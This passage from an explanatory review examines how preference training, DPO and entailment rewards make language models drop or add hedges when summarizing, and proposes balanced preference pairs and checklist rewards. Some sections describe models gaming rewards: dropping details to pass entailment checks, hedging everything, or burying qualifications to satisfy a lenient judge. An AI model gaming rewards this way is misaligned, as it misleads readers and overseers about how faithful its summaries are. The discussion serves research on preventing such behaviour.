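Training on human preferences can amplify a slight dislike of hedges. Suppose raters compare "The drug reduces pain" with "The drug may reduce pain" without seeing the source, and 60% choose the first because it is clearer. An accurate reward model will score the first about 0.4 points higher. A chat model that only maximizes its score will then drop the "may" every time, rather than 60% of the time. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, which limits the effect.

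Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that something like this explains the broad conclusions in their experiments, because raters may favor responses that sound confident and widely applicable. They did not test this explanation.

### Evidence from question answering

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) was an early attempt to trace confident wording to preference training. When base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 answered questions, they used more hedges than expressions of certainty. The preference-trained versions did the opposite.

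The researchers also examined four sets of human comparisons used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so a response with a hedge won about 47% of the time. Because expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, raters seem to have disliked hedges rather than favored certainty.

The reward model had a much larger bias. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. By the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges implies that people would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. These scores probably exaggerate the bias in ordinary use, because the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them.

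Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a low confidence score (0 to 3) to one copy of a response and a high score (7 to 10) to another. Reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether or not the response was good. The researchers also compared two chat models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

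The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Fein and colleagues did not use the reward models to train a chat model, so their results don't show how much of the bias would reach a user.

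In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. After tuning, the models' stated confidence was a better guide to their accuracy, but their internal probabilities were a worse one.

Preference training can also add hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained an image-describing model on preferences from a language model instead of people. The number of hedges in its responses to three tests rose from 1,874 to 4,263. Preference training therefore seems to push wording toward whatever the judge favors. This could also explain why some recent models add qualifications that have no basis in the source, but nobody has shown that it does.

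### Evidence from summaries and rewriting

There is much less evidence on summaries. *Relying on the Unreliable* includes summaries as one of its four sets of comparisons, but the published percentages combine all four.

Two studies show that preference training can also flatten the emotional tone of a summary. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that this training suppressed sentiment by 25 to 40%, depending on the method. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports that a measure of variation in sentiment fell from 0.210 to 0.121. Adding a training term that discouraged changes in sentiment raised it to 0.167, recovering about half the loss. A similar term might protect hedges, but sentiment and certainty are different, and a neutral tone could even make a summary sound more cautious.

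In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then used a model judge to compare how certain each version sounded. In one example, a report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. When models summarized or rewrote whole research abstracts, the stated certainty changed in 15 to 25% of the claims, depending on the model, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. People checked the judge's ratings of single sentences but not of whole documents.

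Belem and colleagues do not conclude that preference training causes models to strengthen claims. Models may instead have learned a confident style of science reporting from news stories. The researchers also found no meaningful correlation between whether a model would endorse a claim and whether it strengthens that claim.

A direct test would be to have one model summarize the same hedged sources before and after preference training and count the hedges it keeps each time. Leng and colleagues made this comparison for answers to questions, but no one appears to have published it for summaries.

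Prompts can partly replace training. Asking only for accuracy backfired for most models in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, but Belem and colleagues gave three more specific instructions: preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. Together, these lowered the share of news-style rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty made rewrites about equally likely to raise or lower it, but many were still wrong.

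Lowering the temperature is not a dependable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, but Belem and colleagues found 9 to 20% more distortion of certainty at that setting.

### The model's uncertainty and the source's

Much of the research on training models to express uncertainty aims for calibration, which means that a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. A summary instead has to report how certain the source is, regardless of the model's own confidence.

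Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write calibrated paragraphs in two steps:

1. The base model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model combined them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the results.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to estimate the probability of possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave the correct answer.

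The reward is −0.05 if the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, −0.51 at 60%, and −3.00 at 5%, so a confident mistake lowers it far more than an admission of doubt. Readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better with these paragraphs than with those from a version trained only to be correct, and the readers were right at least as often. The method also worked on science questions and biographies that were not part of the training.

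But this reward can make a summary less faithful. The table shows what each goal requires when a model summarizes a review of a pain drug.

| What the model's training data suggest | Review rates certainty low | Review rates certainty high |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | Calibrated: "reduces pain". Faithful: "may reduce pain" | Both: "reduces pain" |
| It is unclear whether the drug works | Both: "may reduce pain" | Calibrated: "may reduce pain". Faithful: "reduces pain" |

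The two goals conflict when the model's information differs from the review's. The model could be right, for example if a large trial came out after the review. The model should then report the review's rating and mention the trial separately, so that readers can tell the two apart.

Other calibration methods have the same limitation. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers with hedges added to reflect the model's own uncertainty and the content left unchanged. A team could adapt this method to summaries by basing the hedges on the source's ratings.

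A hedge is also a poor signal of a model's own confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models and found that their confidence when using a phrase such as "I think" varied from task to task. A reader who finds a "may" in a summary can't tell whether it came from the source or from the model. A summary can avoid this ambiguity by saying whose uncertainty it is, as in "The reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty."

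### Fine-tuning on expert summaries

The simplest method is to train a model on many sources paired with expert summaries, so that it gives the experts' words a higher probability. It therefore also learns to leave out what the experts left out.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) shows how much training examples matter. Its main dataset, XSum, uses the opening sentence of each BBC news article as a summary of the rest. Human raters judged only 23.6% of these sentences fully supported by the rest of the article. For a model fine-tuned on them, 27.3% of summaries were judged fully supported. Removing the 40% of training examples that failed an entailment check raised this to 31.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

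Expert summaries are better training examples than opening sentences, but they can also have gaps, as Cochrane's plain-language summaries did. A team should therefore score its training examples against a list of qualifications and discard any that omit an essential one. CaseSumm's fine-tuned Mistral also shows that a model can learn an expert's style without the expert's accuracy.

Fine-tuning gives the model no score to exploit, but the model can still learn a shortcut. If most of the training summaries contain "may", it might write "may" even for highly certain findings. The examples should include enough firm findings that overusing "may" clearly raises the training loss.

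#### Training on an artificial task

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) describes training models to pick names from a random list, such as the first five that start with E. A program can check the answers instantly, so the training doesn't need expert summaries. The researchers then tested whether it reduced unsupported content in real tasks, including writing clinical reports and summarizing meetings.

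Training only a set of numbers attached to the model's standing instructions, while also training it to keep its usual responses to other prompts, reduced the share of the Orca model's clinical reports with unsupported content from 47.0% to 28.6%. But training the whole model on the names raised the average rate of unsupported content across three real tasks from 25.8% to 31.3%.

This method targeted invented content, not omissions. A version for preserving qualifications could give a model a list of made-up findings, each with a random certainty rating, and ask for a summary with the correct rating beside every finding. A program could check the ratings as easily as it checks names. It is unclear whether the skill would carry over to real reviews.

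### Pairs that differ by one qualification

Preference training could also teach a model to keep qualifications, if the preferred summary in each pair is the one that keeps them. A team would copy a good summary, remove one qualification from the copy and label the copy as rejected. The two summaries are otherwise identical, so the missing qualification is the only reason for the preference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It reduces

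loss = −log σ(β × [log(change in probability of chosen) − log(change in probability of rejected)])

where σ is the function that turns score differences into probabilities in the reward model's formula, each change is the summary's probability now divided by its probability before training, and β sets how strongly the model responds. Suppose training doubles the probability of "The drug may reduce pain" and halves that of "The drug reduces pain". The changes are 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

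A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the ratio. The loss would be just as low if the chosen summary became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates training, so DPO often fails to make the chosen response more probable. They propose a version that limits the rejected response's influence. Without such a limit, a model could learn to avoid "The drug reduces pain" but switch to a third wording that also lacks the "may".

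#### Results from similar pairs

No published test appears to have used pairs of summaries that differ only in a qualification, but two studies come close. One of them, *PA-RAG* (2024), trains models to answer questions from several documents. It creates incomplete answers by deleting some of the relevant documents from the prompt and having the model answer from the rest. A team could similarly delete a review's certainty ratings before generating the rejected summary, whose omissions would then resemble those that models really make.

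Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, built each preference pair around one explicit standard. One judge scored how well a response met the standard, and another scored its general quality without seeing the standard. Training on 20,000 of these synthetic pairs gave better results on four general benchmarks than training on 35,000 pairs labeled by people. With pairs based on public statutes, two Qwen3 models gained 4.9 to 6.6 points on Chinese legal benchmarks. The method therefore helps with legal tasks, but a standard such as "keeps every condition in the ruling" would still need to be tested.

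#### Learning to hedge everything

If the training pairs are one-sided, with the chosen summary always having one more hedge than the rejected one, a model can easily satisfy the training by adding hedges everywhere. DPO can change wording this much, as shown by the image model described earlier, whose hedges more than doubled.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes the general problem. When a kind of response appears in the training only as the rejected one, the model may avoid it even where it would be right. The proposed remedy is to pair each rejection with a related prompt for which the same response is the better one. For summaries, the two pairs could be:

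| Source | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce pain. | The drug may reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. |
| The drug reduces pain. | The drug reduces pain. | The drug may reduce pain. |

Each summary is now chosen once and rejected once, so the model can do well only by reading the source. Leng and colleagues balanced their reward model training similarly, rewarding high confidence in good responses and low confidence in bad ones. With a related method that adjusts the reward for stated confidence, they cut the average gap between Llama 3 8B's confidence and its accuracy on commonsense questions from 17 percentage points to under 5, without reducing accuracy.

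The reliability of the labels also depends on who assigns them. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that had learned to produce repetitive or invented text because its teacher model still scored such text highly. DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge reduced the invented text. But model judges are poor at noticing omissions, so a team will get more reliable labels if it removes the qualification from a summary itself and labels that version as worse.

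### Reinforcement learning with an entailment reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries and a program scores them. Roit and colleagues used an entailment model for the score. Their reward had two parts:

reward = (1 − α) × log(probability that the source entails the summary) + α × (closeness to the original model)

The second part preserves the model's ability to write useful summaries, and α sets its weight. The table gives results for the largest model on XSum. Length is in words and punctuation marks.

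| Training | Passed the entailment check | Fully supported, according to people | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

Human ratings of support doubled, and the raters also judged that the summaries covered the main points better. But the entailment model accepted almost all the summaries from the last version, while people accepted little more than half. Many of the remaining errors were added names, places or job titles that the entailment model had not detected.

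The summaries also got shorter, which is the main danger for qualifications. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which a summary's entailment result changed during training, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, for example by changing "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In another 13, it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

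Some of those deletions were probably improvements, because the original model often invented details. But the entailment reward is the same whether a deleted detail was true or false. The smallest model deleted the most, and its summaries were about half as long as the reference summaries.

### Adding a reward for kept qualifications

A checklist or rubric reward can make omission costly. A program scores each summary's kept share and adds it to the reward:

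reward = entailment + w × kept share

Entailment is 1 if the source supports the summary and 0 if it doesn't, w is the weight of the new term, and the kept share counts as 1 if the source has no qualifications to keep. The table applies the formula to a one-sentence summary of two made-up sources. The first reads "The drug reduced pain. The certainty of this evidence is very low." The second reads only "The drug reduced pain."

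| Summary | Reward when certainty is very low | Reward when there is no qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain. | 1 | 1 + w |
| The drug reduced pain, but the evidence is very uncertain. | 1 + w | w |

With entailment alone (w = 0), both summaries of the first source score 1, so the model isn't rewarded for including the certainty rating. A real entailment model might score the shorter summary higher, since each extra claim could fail the check. Any positive weight gives the summary that keeps the rating a higher score. For the second source, the summary without a warning always scores one point higher.

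#### When the weight is too large

A model that read perfectly would therefore choose the right summary at any positive weight. But suppose the ratings are in a table far from the findings, and the model can't tell whether a particular finding has a low one. If the chance that it does is p, the average rewards are

without a warning: 1 + (1 − p) × w

with a warning: p + w

The warning pays whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + w).

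| Weight of the kept share | The model gains by adding a warning if the chance that it applies is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |

With a weight of 9, the model should add a warning even when there is an 80% chance that the source contains none, so four out of five such warnings would be false.

The weight is in effect the number of false warnings a team will accept to avoid one lost qualification. A team could base it on how much harm each mistake would do to its readers. It could also subtract a point for each qualification that the source doesn't support. At a weight of 4, this penalty would raise the threshold from 20% to 33%.

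#### Results from related rewards

The closest tests to this kind of training combine other rewards. *MaxIM* (2026) trained models to summarize research papers and conversations, updating the summaries as new text arrived. The reward included terms for giving enough information and for staying consistent. Without the consistency term, contradictions in the conversation summaries rose from 4.27% to 6.48%, and accuracy on a task using the research papers fell by almost 15 percentage points. Rewarding coverage can therefore encourage speculation, so a reward for the share of qualifications kept should not replace the entailment term.

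Rewarding a model for useful summaries may not teach it to keep qualifications either. *RASPER* (2026) trains a model to summarize clinical notes by rewarding summaries that help another program predict what happens to the patient. If "pneumonia" leads to better predictions than "possible pneumonia", the training will favor leaving out "possible".

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) provides a measure that a team could turn into a training reward. It lists the uncertain statements in a clinical text, then calculates what share of them a rewritten version mentions and what share of those keep the same level of uncertainty. If a text has ten uncertain diagnoses, and a summary mentions eight and keeps the level of uncertainty for six, the two rates are 80% and 75%. Their product, 60%, is the share of all ten diagnoses that the summary reports with the original level of uncertainty.

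Training should not reward only the accuracy of the uncertain diagnoses that a summary mentions. A summary that reported one of ten uncertain diagnoses correctly and left out the other nine would score 100%.

#### How a model could exploit a checklist

A model could put every qualification in a paragraph at the end, or write a vague warning that a lenient judge accepts as covering several qualifications. Requiring the judge to quote a passage that links each qualification to its finding would prevent both.

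Rewarding the number of hedges would be worse still. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes hedges that tie a claim to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without giving a reason. In a sample of 225 argumentative texts, performed hesitancy was twice as common in texts by language models as in texts by people. The prompts may have encouraged this by asking the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", but a reward for sounding careful would have the same effect.

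A checklist has a practical advantage over a single entailment score, because separate marks for each qualification could direct the reward to the relevant sentences. Roit and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of each summary, which worked for one-sentence summaries. In a 500-word summary, a single score gives the model little information about which sentence was wrong.

### Tests on legal and scientific documents

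Few of these studies used court rulings or research papers, and none measured whether training made summaries keep more qualifications. Roit and colleagues used news articles and Reddit posts. Jones and colleagues used 207 conversations between doctors and patients, but counted only unsupported content. *MaxIM* used research papers but did not check for hedges or certainty ratings. In law, Wang and colleagues tested general legal ability, and CaseSumm's training rewarded similarity to official syllabuses.

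Belem and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning as ways to preserve certainty, but they tried only prompts and changes in how models choose words. They did not test any legal texts.

Cochrane reviews would be a good place to start, because the reviewers have already rated the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, and a program can compare those ratings with a summary. A team could train one copy of a model on one-sided pairs and another on balanced pairs, then measure how often each drops necessary hedges or adds needless ones when summarizing new reviews. Testing the same models on split court decisions would show whether they had learned to preserve a source's qualifications in general or only to copy GRADE wording.
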